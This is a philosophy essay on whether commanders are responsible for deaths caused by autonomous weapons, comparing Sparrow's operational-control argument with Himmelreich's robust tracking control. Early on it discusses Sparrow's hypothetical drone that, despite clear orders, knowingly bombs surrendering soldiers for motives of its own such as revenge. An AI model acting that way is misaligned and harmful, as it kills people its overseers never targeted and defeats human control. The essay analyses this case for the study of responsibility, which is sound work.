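# Operational control and robust tracking control: two accounts of when a commander is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does

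## Why responsibility for an autonomous weapon's killing turns on control

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. When one kills people it should not have killed, the obvious person to hold responsible is the commander who deployed it, and philosophers have argued for almost twenty years over whether that would be fair. They disagree mostly about how much control a commander keeps over such a weapon and how much control a person needs in order to be responsible for a death. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) and Johannes Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) take opposing positions.

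Both papers start from a case in which an uncrewed aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have shown that they want to surrender. The law of war forbids such an attack. The two versions differ in what happens inside the machine.

In Sparrow's version, the soldiers have laid down their weapons and pose no immediate threat. The aircraft makes no targeting error, and its orders are clear. It attacks with full knowledge of the situation and the likely consequences, for reasons of its own that Sparrow leaves open. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it may have wanted to frighten the enemy troops looking on, or to avenge robots recently lost in battle. Whatever its reasons, they do not justify the killing, and a human who acted on them would immediately face a war crimes charge.

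In Himmelreich's case, a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets, and the drone wrongly identifies surrendering soldiers as legitimate. Himmelreich calls this an error of belief, because the drone aims only at legitimate targets but is wrong about which those are. He warns readers not to confuse this case with Sparrow's, in which the drone commits an error of intent by setting out to kill people it knows to be illegitimate targets. An error of intent makes it much more tempting to say that the machine, not the commander, did the killing, so it is worth checking which case prompts that thought.

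### How far present weapons choose their own targets

The definition of an autonomous weapon given above is the usual one. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, finds that the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch use variants of it. Writers on the subject also classify weapons by the human's role. Oimann (2023) explains in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* that a human "in the loop" selects the targets, one "on the loop" supervises and can step in, and one "out of the loop" does neither.

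Weapons that fit the definition have existed for decades. Wood counts the close-in systems that most navies use to intercept missiles, and many loitering munitions, which wait over an area until they find something to attack. The use of such weapons where people are is newer. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones hit a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators think the drones were fully autonomous because they had no antennas for contact with an operator, sent no radio signals in flight, and carried small computers trained to recognise certain kinds of target, according to the news outlet Meduza (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* report. The investigators believe that an operator programs the drone to fly to a general target, such as a gas station, and the drone then picks the exact object, such as a propane tank. These are the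 findings of one side in the war, although reporters did see the computers in the wreckage of two such drones. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these deaths are the first that Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. Until then, according to Meduza, machine vision used at scale had only locked onto targets that an operator had already chosen. Ukraine is testing its own target-selecting systems in Crimea.

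None of these machines comes close to the avenging aircraft. Sparrow sets aside "fire and forget" weapons, which he thinks raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range arms. He worries about weapons that would act for reasons that depend on their own internal states, something like beliefs and desires, and would revise those states as they learned. A drone that has learned to recognise propane tanks can make the kind of mistake Himmelreich describes, but it is hard to see how it could have a motive of the kind Sparrow has in mind.

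### What responsibility is, and what it requires

The dispute over autonomous weapons concerns backward-looking responsibility, which Himmelreich describes as something a person acquires through what they have done or brought about, and which permits other people to react to them in certain ways. Forward-looking responsibility, by contrast, is a duty to do something, such as an officer's duty to keep a minefield marked.

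A person responsible for a harm may be answerable for it, which means they owe others an explanation and perhaps an apology. They may also be accountable, which means they are open to blame or resentment. Suppose an officer orders an artillery strike on an ammunition depot after making every reasonable check, and a shell kills a farmer nobody knew was there. The farmer's family can demand to know why the officer ordered the strike. Whether they may also resent the officer depends on further facts, such as whether the checks were as careful as they looked.

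Sparrow and Himmelreich may disagree partly because they are asking about different kinds of responsibility. Sparrow asks whom to try for a war crime, and he ties responsibility to praise, blame, punishment and reward, which are matters of accountability. Himmelreich claims less for his commander, who might be answerable without being blameworthy. But Sparrow also thinks that the relatives of the dead are entitled to learn who is responsible and what that person's reasons were, which sounds a lot like a demand for answerability. He also thinks that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. So he could not leave answerability to Himmelreich and keep the rest of his argument.

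Two preconditions of responsibility matter here. Under the control condition, a person is responsible for something only if they had control over it. The epistemic condition requires that they knew of it or could have foreseen it. A person can easily meet one condition without the other. A passenger may see that the driver is about to hit a cyclist but be unable to prevent it. A guest who flips a light switch that someone has wired to a bomb controls whether the bomb goes off, but has no way of knowing it is there. Meeting both does not guarantee responsibility, since there may be other conditions. But failing either one rules it out, so anyone arguing that nobody is responsible can appeal to them.

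### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made that argument about learning machines in general in *The responsibility gap* (2004), before anyone applied it to weapons. Traditionally, he wrote, we hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for the consequences of using it. But he argued that neither can predict, even in principle, what a machine that learns will do (he had neural networks and genetic algorithms in mind), so it would be wrong to hold either morally responsible or legally liable. Society can give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face a gap that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility cannot bridge. Oimann credits Sparrow with applying the idea to autonomous weapons.

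Put this way, the argument is about prediction, and so about the epistemic condition. But Himmelreich also quotes Matthias as holding that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take on responsibility for them, which concerns the control condition. The two claims are easily conflated in this literature, but only the claim about control gives Sparrow's argument the support it needs.

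Himmelreich knew of no definition of a responsibility gap in terms of necessary and sufficient conditions, so he supplied one. A situation gives rise to a gap if and only if:

1. a merely minimal agent does *x*;
2. no one is responsible for *x*; and
3. if a human person had done *x*, that person would be responsible for *x*.

A minimal agent is something that can form beliefs, make decisions and act on them, but cannot be morally responsible for what it does. Himmelreich means "decisions" in the thin sense in which a driverless car decides to stop when a traffic light is about to turn red. Companies and other organised groups may be minimal agents too, though some philosophers think that groups can be responsible in their own right. The first condition excludes floods and landslides, which also kill people without anyone being responsible, but do not leave us with the same sense that a culprit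 is missing. Himmelreich admits that it does not exclude animals, since all three conditions seem to hold when a bear mauls a hiker. This makes him hesitant to say that responsibility gaps are a moral problem in themselves. He grants that they are, at least for weapons, so that he can consider whether such a gap exists.

The two surrender cases also differ on the third condition. It plainly holds for Sparrow's aircraft, since a human who knowingly bombed surrendering soldiers for those reasons would be a war criminal. Whether the condition holds for Himmelreich's drone is less clear. A human in the drone's position, who honestly took the soldiers for legitimate targets, would have to answer for the bombing, but whether they would also deserve blame depends on how reasonable the mistake was. If it was reasonable, there may be no gap in blame in the drone's case either, only a gap in answerability.

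### Ruling out the candidates

The second condition, that no one is responsible, still has to be established, and in many cases it does not hold. An engineer may have programmed a weapon to target civilians, or an operator may have used it to make an unlawful attack. Oimann calls these easy cases because a person has used the weapon as a tool for a crime. If the operators at Zaporizhzhia meant to hit civilians at a gas station, theirs is an easy case, regardless of how the drone found the propane tank. In a hard case, the weapon does harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly. Hard cases require examining each candidate for responsibility separately, and Sparrow considers the programmer, the commander and the machine.

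He thinks it fair to hold the programmers responsible only if they were negligent, and they may not have been. If they warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle anyway. In that case there is no responsibility gap, because the commander is responsible. His more important reason for not blaming the programmers is that a weapon that learns from its experience can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Past some point, blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

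Sparrow also argues against holding the machine itself responsible. In his view, to be morally responsible is to be a proper object of praise or blame, and so of reward or punishment. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would count as punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that moved us as human suffering does. If it later turned out to be innocent, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it. A machine that met these conditions would be a full moral person, and there would be little point in sending it to war in a soldier's place, because its death would matter as much as the soldier's. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever meet this standard, and he is confident that none will in the foreseeable future. One could dispute the link between responsibility and suffering, but Himmelreich does not. He assumes that autonomous weapons are minimal agents,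 so neither he nor Sparrow holds the machine responsible.

An argument by elimination can fail if its list of candidates leaves someone out, and this list is short. Himmelreich mentions writers who would add politicians or divide the responsibility among several people, but he sets these proposals aside and concentrates on the commander. That is reasonable enough, because if the commander is responsible, there is no responsibility gap, whoever else is also responsible.

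The commander could turn out not to be responsible for lack of foresight or for lack of control. Some defenders of the responsibility gap have argued from lack of foresight, but Himmelreich is not convinced. Neither humans nor machines can perfectly tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones, and any commander can foresee that a weapon will sometimes get it wrong. Armed forces will test a new weapon before they deploy it and tell commanders how often it fails. We also expect more foresight from people when the stakes are high and when their role is to make decisions that affect others. Himmelreich does not call this argument conclusive, and it shows only that a commander can foresee mistakes of this general kind, not that the drone will bomb these soldiers on this day. But an artillery officer cannot foresee exactly where a stray shell will land either, and Sparrow agrees that the officer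 is responsible for it. Sparrow bases his case on the commander's lack of control, not on the weapon's unpredictability.

Sparrow argues that once a weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander is not responsible for the deaths that follow, because the orders influenced the attack without determining it. Such a commander lacks what may be called operational control, in which the orders determine what the weapon does, including which target it attacks. Himmelreich argues that the commander can be responsible, at least for having taken the risk of a wrongful bombing, because that risk would not have existed without the order to deploy. He calls this kind of control robust tracking control, which means that in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome occurs if the commander gives the order and not otherwise.

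## Sparrow: a commander does not control a weapon that chooses its own targets

Sparrow wrote his argument as continuous prose, and a reader has to gather some of its premises from passing remarks. Set out in order, it runs as follows:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if its nature typically makes it impossible to hold anyone fairly responsible for the people it kills.
2. We can fairly hold someone responsible for a death only if they had control over it.
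3. Once a weapon chooses its own targets, its programmers have no control over whom it kills.
4. The commander has no such control either, because orders influence what the weapon does without determining it.
5. The weapon cannot be responsible, because we could not punish it.
6. There are no other candidates.
7. So we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible for the people such a weapon kills (from 2 to 6).
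8. So it is wrong to fight with such a weapon (from 1 and 7).

The second premise is the control condition. Sparrow never states it as a general principle, but he relies on it when he objects to blaming officers for machines "whose decisions they did not control". Himmelreich states the condition explicitly in his reconstruction of the argument and accepts it. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the argument's conclusion but still call the argument the most important one against killer robots.

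### Why someone must be responsible for each death

The first premise belongs to just war theory, which covers when a war is justified and how soldiers may fight it. Sparrow thinks that the rules for fighting, such as the rule that soldiers must distinguish legitimate targets from illegitimate ones, presuppose responsible people. If nobody is responsible for an attack that kills villagers, then nobody has broken that rule.

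He also argues from respect, saying that the least we owe our enemies is that someone accept responsibility for the decision to kill them. Otherwise, he thinks, we treat them like vermin. His claim that the relatives should learn who was responsible, and why that person acted, comes from the same idea. He adds a practical reason. Courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify who is responsible for them, and he expects disastrous consequences for the conduct of war if prosecutions stop. This reason is weaker than it looks, because a policy of always putting the commander on trial might deter crimes just as well, whether or not it was fair to commanders. Sparrow returns to that policy at the end of his paper.

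Sparrow wants someone to be responsible for each death in a war, so the premise covers lawful killing as well as crimes such as the bombing of surrendering soldiers. If his conclusion holds, nobody is responsible for the crew's deaths even when a drone destroys an enemy tank exactly as its commander hoped. Sparrow does not discuss a case like this, and some readers will take this implication as a reason to doubt one of the later premises.

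Sparrow accepts that nobody will be responsible for some accidental deaths in war, which he calls regrettable but inevitable failures to live up to the principle. His premise rules out a weapon only if such deaths are typical of it. He suggests that anti-personnel mines and weapons of mass destruction already fail this test. Critics usually object that these weapons do not distinguish soldiers from civilians, but one could also object that nobody who uses them takes responsibility for deciding who dies.

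One objection is that we do blame whoever orders a nuclear strike. Sparrow answers in a note that we blame that person because they should have expected civilian deaths, and because nobody else could plausibly be responsible. He adds that perhaps neither reason applies to an autonomous weapon. It is odd for him to doubt the second reason, because he later denies that the weapon can be responsible. He presumably means that the weapon's own decision makes the commander a less natural person to blame, even though the weapon cannot be held responsible instead.

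### Why human approval of each attack may not last

An army could avoid the problem by having a person approve every attack. When Sparrow wrote in 2002 to the manager of Future Combat Systems, a US Army project that the press described as building a "robot army", the manager was quick to insist that human approval was the plan. Sparrow agrees that this would work in the short to medium term.

Sparrow does not expect human supervision to last, because armies want autonomous weapons for their military advantages and a human supervisor takes some of those advantages away. Air combat especially may come to require decisions faster than a person can make them. An enemy can also jam the link between a weapon and its operator, or attack the communications system and disable all the robots at once. Once one country has weapons that work without supervision, every other country has a strong incentive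 to build them too.

*Robots and respect* (Sparrow 2016) adds more such reasons. Remotely piloted aircraft send so much data that satellite capacity limits how many can fly in one theatre of war. Submarines must keep radio silence before and during combat. Drone patrols are mostly very boring, and tired pilots cause accidents. If Ukrainian investigators are right, the drones that hit Zaporizhzhia fit the forecast, because they had no radio link for the enemy to jam.

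*Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers should work with robots, likewise calls it paradoxical to pursue autonomous systems and then limit them to meet requirements for human control. But it also maintains that there is always a chain of human responsibility. So one can accept Sparrow's forecast about supervision without accepting his claim about commanders.

The argument does not depend on the forecast. If armies do keep a person in charge of every attack, it still applies to the weapons they have declined to use. A person's approval may also mean less than it seems. Sparrow describes research on cockpit software that interprets radar and other data and shows the pilot moving icons, each marked with what the object probably is, whether it is friend or foe, how threatening it is and where it is likely to go. The pilot decides whether to fire, but relies on the software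 to identify what is out there. Sparrow leaves open whether the pilot is responsible for shooting down an airliner that the software has marked as a bomber. The example suggests that the problem he raises could begin before any weapon chooses a target.

### The programmers and the machine

Sparrow excuses the programmers, provided they were not negligent, because he thinks a weapon's learning breaks the connection between them and the result, and their responsibility would depend on that connection. He says they could neither control nor predict the outcome. He cannot rely on prediction in the same way in the commander's case, as his own discussion of artillery shows.

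Sparrow excuses the machine because he thinks a responsible agent must be one we could punish. Courts often fail to punish people who are plainly guilty, for instance because they have fled, but Sparrow says in a note that punishing them would still be appropriate. He thinks it makes no sense, however, to call something guilty if we cannot even imagine what punishing it would be.

*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, disputes this. It describes a robot with "machine guilt", an internal state that represents a wrong the robot has done and how serious it was. When people criticise the robot, this state makes it revise its view of what it may do. The essay argues that such a robot could be responsible and blameworthy even though it would feel no pain.

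Whether correcting the machine counts as punishment depends on what punishment is for. Sparrow assumes that whoever is punished must suffer, though he concedes that this may not hold if the aim is education or rehabilitation. He also imagines a grieving relative who doubts that the machine has been punished enough, and a software update would hardly settle that doubt. The commander is the remaining candidate for responsibility.

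### Artillery and smart weapons

Sparrow begins with an argument against his own position, which is that an officer who sends a weapon into battle accepts the risk that it will go wrong and so is responsible for what it does. Armed forces favor this view, and it matches how we treat other weapons that sometimes kill the wrong people. An artillery officer who orders a barrage is responsible for the decision to fire, even if some shells land off target and kill people the officer never meant to harm. Sparrow grants that the comparison with artillery may be close enough if a weapon's autonomy means only that we cannot reliably predict what it will do.

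He then argues that autonomy must be more than unpredictability. Otherwise, the more autonomous a weapon became, the less we could trust it to hit the right target. But people normally expect smart weapons to be more reliable than dumb ones, and hope that future weapons will be able to tell soldiers from civilians. So a weapon can become more autonomous and more reliable at once. Unlike a guided missile, which steers itself towards a target that somebody else has chosen, an autonomous weapon chooses its own target.

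Suppose that one artillery shell in twenty lands where it should not, while only one in a thousand of a drone's attacks hits the wrong people. If the drone really chooses its own targets, Sparrow is committed to saying that the artillery officer is responsible for the stray shells but the drone's commander is not responsible for the drone's mistakes. This looks backwards, because the drone's commander took a far smaller risk. Sparrow's answer has to be that the drone's mistakes, unlike stray shells, are the weapon's own choices.

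Sparrow's comparison between smart and dumb weapons gives good reason to think that autonomy involves something besides unpredictability, but not that this relieves the commander of responsibility. He says that an autonomous weapon "could" attack the wrong target, in a sense that he admits is somewhat mysterious and leaves to the theory of free will. He infers from the weapon's autonomy that its orders influence its actions but do not determine them. He argues that the risk of blaming officers for decisions they did not control grows as the machines become more autonomous, and that "at some point" it is no longer fair to hold the commander responsible, but he does not say where that point is.

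### What it takes for orders to determine an attack

Sparrow never defines the control that the commander lacks. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, read him as saying that commanders would keep a general influence over the machine, but that their orders would no longer directly determine things like which targets it selects. "Operational control" describes what they would then lack, though neither Sparrow nor Himmelreich uses the phrase. Armed forces use it differently, to mean a commander's formal authority to direct assigned units. A commander could have complete authority of that kind over a drone and still not determine what it attacks.

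The word "determine" is hard to interpret. It cannot mean that the order makes the result certain, because Sparrow holds the artillery officer responsible for where a shell lands even though the wind and the wear on the barrel also affect it.

Sparrow's remarks about autonomy suggest a better reading. He writes that an autonomous agent's actions originate in the agent and reflect its ends, and that a fully autonomous agent has in some sense chosen those ends by reasoning from its own experience. He contrasts this with an agent whose actions are determined by its nature or by somebody else's ends. On this reading, an order determines an attack if no other agent decides whom to kill after the order is given. An order can still meet this condition when wind pushes a shell off course, because wind has no ends. A weapon that picks its victims for its own reasons, however, decides something that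 the order left open.

Sparrow thinks that a weapon's choice not only weakens the commander's control but also prevents us from holding the commander responsible. In his view, when an agent acts autonomously, we cannot hold anyone else responsible for its actions, because the agent is their author and we cannot attribute them to others. Simpson and Müller trace the idea of autonomy behind this principle roughly to Kant, for whom an autonomous agent acts for reasons and chooses its own ends.

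Read strictly, the principle is too strong. A gangster who hires a killer is responsible for the murder, although the killer acts freely. Sparrow himself calls the principle an oversimplification in note 26. He accepts that other people may be responsible for assisting an agent or for the circumstances in which it acts, and may come to share some responsibility for the outcome. But he still holds that the act itself belongs to the agent who performed it, and that other people are not responsible for that act.

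The concession matters because the argument needs the conclusion that nobody is responsible. A commander who armed a weapon and sent it over a village surely helped to create the circumstances in which the villagers died. If a share of responsibility for the outcome is enough to satisfy the first premise, there is no responsibility gap. Sparrow could reply that respect for the dead requires someone to be responsible for the decision to kill them, which is different from being responsible for sending the weapon out. Himmelreich's commander is responsible for sending the weapon out and taking the risk, so if this reply is right, that responsibility does not satisfy the first premise.

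Operational control is a causal idea, but only in a limited sense. Sparrow distinguishes moral responsibility from merely causal responsibility, which a robot can have for a death just as a faulty brake can. The commander is one of the causes of what an autonomous weapon does, since it would not have attacked if nobody had deployed it, and Sparrow does not deny this. On his account, we can attribute a death to the person who gave the order if the order led to it only through things like shells and fuses, which have no ends, but not if it led to it through another agent's decision, even if the death would never have happened without the order. Himmelreich's test for control, by contrast, makes no exception for cases where something else makes a decision between the order and the death.

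### Child soldiers and the space between tool and person

The claim about authorship fits fully autonomous agents best, and Sparrow does not expect weapons to become such agents. If they did, they would be responsible for their own actions and there would be no responsibility gap. So he has to explain how a weapon could be autonomous enough to free its commander from responsibility but not enough to bear it itself. His example of such an agent is a child soldier.

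Children can make and carry out a wide range of decisions, and in 2007 Sparrow thought them much more autonomous than any existing robot. But children below a certain age do not understand the full moral dimensions of what they do in combat. They therefore cannot understand how a punishment relates to their crime, and he concludes that they are not morally responsible. Yet they have enough autonomy that the people who order them into action do not control them, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for the deaths. He mentions Angola and Liberia, where child armies had recently fought. When such armies fight, he writes, "no one is in control", and no one is responsible for the deaths of the civilians they kill.

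Sparrow also uses the comparison to distinguish autonomous weapons from artillery. He points out that sending a child assassin to find a particular enemy may be a more reliable way to kill that person than dropping a bomb from a great height. The child will probably kill the right person but might not, because the child can act autonomously. So if Sparrow is right, an officer can lack control of a weapon even when it is more reliable than one the officer does control.

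From this he infers that there is a space with fuzzy edges between tools and moral persons. Things below it have little or no autonomy. They can play a causal part in a death but not a moral one, and if anyone is responsible, it is whoever put them in a position to do so. Beings above it are responsible for their own actions, and we can punish them, and they have moral claims on us. An entity in the space has internal states that function as ends, and it is complex enough that we can no longer attribute its actions to the people who set it in motion. But it is not enough of a moral agent to be fully responsible for those actions. Simpson and Müller call the result a "near-autonomy responsibility gap". They think it very plausible that such gaps exist, though they deny that killer robots create one.

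Much of Sparrow's argument depends on what "function as ends" means. An adult's decision can block attribution to others because the adult chose their own ends through reasoning and experience. A weapon in the middle space has not fully chosen its ends in that way, or it would be close to the top. So Sparrow needs a weaker kind of authorship that still blocks attribution to the commander, and his main evidence that it exists is the case of children.

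### Which weapons the argument condemns

Sparrow's view of a weapon depends on where it falls in this range. For weapons of low autonomy there is no gap, because the officer who uses them is responsible, as with artillery. He thought in 2007 that existing autonomous weapons were still of this kind. One of the more complex weapons he surveyed was LOCAAS, a small jet-powered munition that the US Air Force was developing. It was meant to search 33 square miles for targets such as armoured vehicles and missile launchers, and to choose among three warhead configurations before attacking. It would have been an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, but nothing in Sparrow's description suggests that it would have had anything like ends of its own. He does not say whether its commander would have been responsible for its choices.

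A 2016 paper by Sparrow makes the threshold a little clearer. He described a range from landmines, which "decide" to explode when something presses on a sensor, to human beings, and wrote that questions about responsibility begin to arise towards the human end. He defined an autonomous weapon there as one that chooses its targets without human oversight and is so complex that, even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what it will attack and why. He added the condition about uncertainty to exclude merely automatic systems such as the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles. Including "why" keeps the definition consistent with what he had said about artillery. He has in mind weapons whose behaviour would be hard to explain without supposing that they have reasons, and his main examples use machine learning or genetic algorithms.

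The Zaporizhzhia drones are hard to place by this standard. Perhaps nobody knew in advance exactly which object they would hit, but one can explain why a drone struck a propane tank by saying that the tank matched what the software had learned to look for. That is hardly a reason of the drone's own, so Sparrow's 2007 argument probably leaves commanders responsible for what such drones do. His 2016 paper also objects that robot killing fails to respect the enemy's humanity, an objection meant to hold even where questions of responsibility do not arise. He concedes that its strongest form depends on regarding the robot itself as the killer, and not as the means by which a commander kills.

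Fully autonomous weapons would leave no gap in responsibility either, because they would be responsible for their own crimes. Sparrow's argument is against the weapons in between. He finds it easy to imagine robots becoming autonomous enough to enter this middle range, but hard to imagine them becoming autonomous enough to leave it.

Sparrow considers a last solution for these weapons, which is to assign responsibility to the commander regardless. He thinks the idea comes naturally because in practice we try to treat everything as either a tool or a full moral agent, and a legislature could easily make it law. Oimann and Tollon help to explain why this would not satisfy him. They count Sparrow among the writers who think that being responsible comes before holding someone responsible. On this view, who is responsible depends on facts about people's capacities and control, and blaming someone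 is right only if it fits those facts. A new law would therefore not make the commander responsible, even though it would let courts punish them.

An army that uses such weapons must therefore wrong either the people they may kill, by holding nobody responsible, or the officer, by holding the officer responsible. Sparrow describes this officer as "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control", which is stronger than anything he has argued for. He accepts that the officer's orders influence the weapon, and he allows in note 26 that people other than the author of an act may share some responsibility for its outcome. If a court punished the officer only in proportion to that share, the officer would have less to complain about, but the relatives of the dead could still ask who had decided on the killing.

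## Himmelreich: a commander controls what depends on the order

Armies hold officers responsible for what other people do. A US Army regulation of 2014, which Himmelreich quotes, makes commanders "responsible for everything their command does or fails to do", although soldiers decide for themselves whether to pull the trigger. He compares an autonomous weapon to a subordinate soldier, since both form aims and act on them. If it is fair to hold commanders responsible for what their soldiers do, a subordinate's decision does not always excuse the commander. But a regulation cannot establish that this is fair, so Himmelreich asks what a commander who takes no direct part in the fighting controls.

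He accepts Sparrow's assumption that responsibility requires control and disputes only the claim that the commander has too little of it. On his definition, a person controls whether an outcome *x* occurs if:

1. there is an order the person can give, such that
2. if the person gave this order, *x* would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
3. if the person did not give it, *x* would not occur in any relevantly similar situation.

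Let *S* be the set of relevantly similar situations, *G* the subset in which the commander gives the order, and *X* the subset in which the outcome occurs. Clause 2 requires that *G* ⊆ *X*, so the outcome occurs in every situation in which the commander gives the order. Clause 3 requires that *X* ⊆ *G*, so the outcome never occurs without the order. Together they require that *G* = *X*, so the outcome occurs in exactly the situations in which the commander gives the order, much as a lamp with a working switch is lit exactly when the switch is on.

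Himmelreich calls this robust tracking control. The outcome tracks the order, and the tracking is robust because it has to hold across a range of situations, not only the actual one. He uses "order" loosely, for any description of a mission that the weapon can process.

Under this definition, control does not depend on what the commander wanted or what the order was for. An officer who types the wrong coordinates into a reliable missile controls the destruction of whatever stands at those coordinates. Himmelreich intends this, because he wants the definition to allow that people can control outcomes they bring about by mistake. Whether the officer deserves blame for the mistake is a separate question.

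### Tracking and difference-making

The idea of tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) to separate knowledge from lucky guesses. Someone who glances at a stopped clock at exactly three o'clock truly believes that it is three, but does not know it. Nozick's explanation is that the belief does not respond to the facts, since the person would have believed the same thing at ten to three. Barrington (2020), in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, writes Nozick's four conditions in symbols, with *p* for a proposition and *Sb(p)* for a person's belief in it:

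1. *p*
2. *Sb(p)*
3. ∼*p* → ∼*Sb(p)*
4. *p* → *Sb(p)*

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nozick, Robert (1938–2002)* (1998), Nozick thought that a person knows something if and only if it is true, the person believes it, they would not believe it if it were false, and they would believe it if it were true. Himmelreich's definition replaces the fact with an order and the belief with an outcome, so an outcome tracks an order when it would happen if the order were given and would not happen otherwise. Unlike Nozick, Himmelreich does not offer conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, and this causes trouble later in his argument.

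Philosophers usually interpret conditionals like these using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. On David Lewis's standard theory, "if the commander had given the order, the drone would have bombed the bridge" is true when the drone bombs the bridge in the worlds most like ours in which the commander gives the order. Lewis also held that no other world is as similar to ours as ours is to itself. So if the commander gave the order and the drone bombed the bridge, the conditional is true, even if the drone could easily have missed.

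Himmelreich's denial that commanders control particular bombings depends on replacing Lewis's rule with a stricter one. Suppose a drone on patrol happens to pick one truck out of fifty. The commander gave the order and the drone bombed the truck, so the first conditional is true under Lewis's rule. The second is also true, because the drone would not have bombed the truck without the order. The commander would then control the bombing of that truck, and of nearly anything else an autonomous weapon hit.

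He cites Christian List and Peter Menzies for the change. In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), they ask whether a mental state, such as an intention, can cause anything if the brain state underlying it is already enough to produce the effect. They understand a cause as something that makes a difference. The presence of *F* makes a difference to the presence of *G* if *G* is present in every relevantly similar situation with *F* and absent in every relevantly similar situation without it. Himmelreich's definition is almost word for word the same, with an order in place of *F*.

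List and Menzies allow worlds slightly different from ours to count as being as close to ours as it is to itself, so what actually happened no longer guarantees that a conditional is true. One of their reasons is that people use such conditionals to predict and decide, often before they know which antecedents will turn out true, so the truth of an antecedent should not affect which inferences are valid. Lewis's rule, however, blocks the inference from "if I stirred sugar into my tea, it would taste sweet" to "if I stirred sugar and castor oil into my tea, it would taste sweet" when I leave the tea alone, but permits it when I have stirred in both. A commander deciding whether to send out a drone also has to reason about what would happen before knowing whether the drone will be sent.

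List and Menzies's example of a drug shows what the stricter test achieves. Suppose that any regular dose of 150 mg or more cures a patient and that smaller doses do not. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference. "More than 50 mg" is too vague, because a patient on 100 mg stays ill, and "exactly 150 mg" is too precise, because a patient on 200 mg also recovers. While List and Menzies adjust the description of the cause to fit the effect, Himmelreich keeps the cause, the commander's order, fixed and adjusts the description of the outcome.

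In his 2015 doctoral thesis, *Agency as difference-making*, Himmelreich argued that responsibility requires causation, and that agents are responsible for their actions in virtue of a causal relation. He also allowed that artificially intelligent systems may be agents of the kind that can be responsible. In his 2019 paper on autonomous weapons, however, he assumes that these weapons cannot be.

### Why raising the probability is not enough

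Himmelreich holds that a commander controls an outcome only if it would not occur without the order. He insists that making the outcome more likely is not enough, though he accepts that his definition could be restated in terms of probabilities with nearly the same result.

A village between two armies might have a 60 percent chance of burning down even if an officer gives no order. If the officer orders a barrage that raises the chance to 90 percent, the officer has made things worse for the village and may have a lot to answer for, but could not have made it safe just by withholding the order. In the most extreme case, an order makes no difference at all. List and Menzies mention a man who takes a contraceptive pill and does not get pregnant. Taking the pill is sufficient for the result in the sense that he never gets pregnant after taking it, but he would not have got pregnant without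 it either.

Clause 2, the other half of the definition, matters more for autonomous weapons. Suppose a region contains fifty trucks, and sending a drone to patrol it raises the probability that the drone bombs any given truck from zero to one in fifty. Without the order, the drone doesn't bomb that truck, so clause 3 holds. But in most situations where the commander gives the order, the truck survives, so clause 2 fails. If raising the probability were enough for control, the commander would control the bombing of each of the fifty trucks, and the responsibility gap argument would fail. Himmelreich deliberately chooses a more demanding definition of control. He notes that it concedes more to people who believe in responsibility gaps, but he thinks he can answer them anyway.

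### Command 1: an order to bomb one compound

In Himmelreich's first case, Command 1, a commander orders an autonomous weapon to bomb an enemy compound at a specific time, and it does. If the weapon is reliable, it would bomb the compound in all relevantly similar situations in which the commander gave the order, and would not bomb it without the order. The commander therefore controls whether the compound is bombed, and so meets the control condition for responsibility for the bombing. Himmelreich adds that one might even call the commander the agent of the bombing, although the weapon carries it out.

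Command 1 is a counterexample to the claim that nobody can control what an autonomous weapon does, but Sparrow's argument does not depend on that claim. He worries about weapons that choose their own targets, and in Command 1 the commander has chosen both the target and the hour. An ordinary cruise missile could carry out the same command. The case is useful mainly because it shows how the definition applies in a simple situation and exposes two assumptions.

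Himmelreich assumes, among other things, an idealised army in which the officers at each level have separate domains of control, so no second commander is in charge of the same area. If a second officer would have ordered the same attack, the compound would be bombed with or without the first officer's order, and clause 3 would fail.

The other assumption is that the weapon is reliable. Real weapons sometimes crash or fail to explode. If even one such failure counts as a relevantly similar situation, the compound does not always blow up when the commander gives the order, so the commander no longer controls the bombing. Himmelreich has to leave such failures out of the comparison, or Command 1 would become a case of risk like the next one.

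### Command 2: an order to patrol

Command 2 is closer to what Sparrow has in mind. A commander orders an autonomous weapon to patrol a large region and engage legitimate targets, and then loses contact with it. The weapon finds a potential target that it can engage only immediately, correctly classifies it as legitimate and attacks. In the surrender case, nobody approved the attack and the attack was a mistake. Himmelreich uses Command 2 to separate these two features, which are easy to confuse, because here nobody approved the attack but it was not a mistake.

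Some writers think that a human controls a weapon only if it never moves from one attack to the next without a human order. Himmelreich partly agrees with them. The commander in Command 2 does not control whether the weapon bombs this particular target, because in some similar situations it would have picked a different target or none. But the commander does control whether the weapon goes out at all, and so whether it might bomb something. Himmelreich distinguishes two outcomes:

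- **Particular outcome:** the weapon bombs this target.
- **Probabilistic outcome:** the weapon bombs some target or no target.

He represents each as a set of possible worlds, as probability theory does with events. When someone rolls a die, the worlds in which it lands on six are a subset of those in which it lands on some number. The roller controls whether it lands on some number, but not whether it lands on six. Similarly, the worlds in which the weapon goes out and bombs this target are a subset of those in which it goes out, whether or not it bombs anything.

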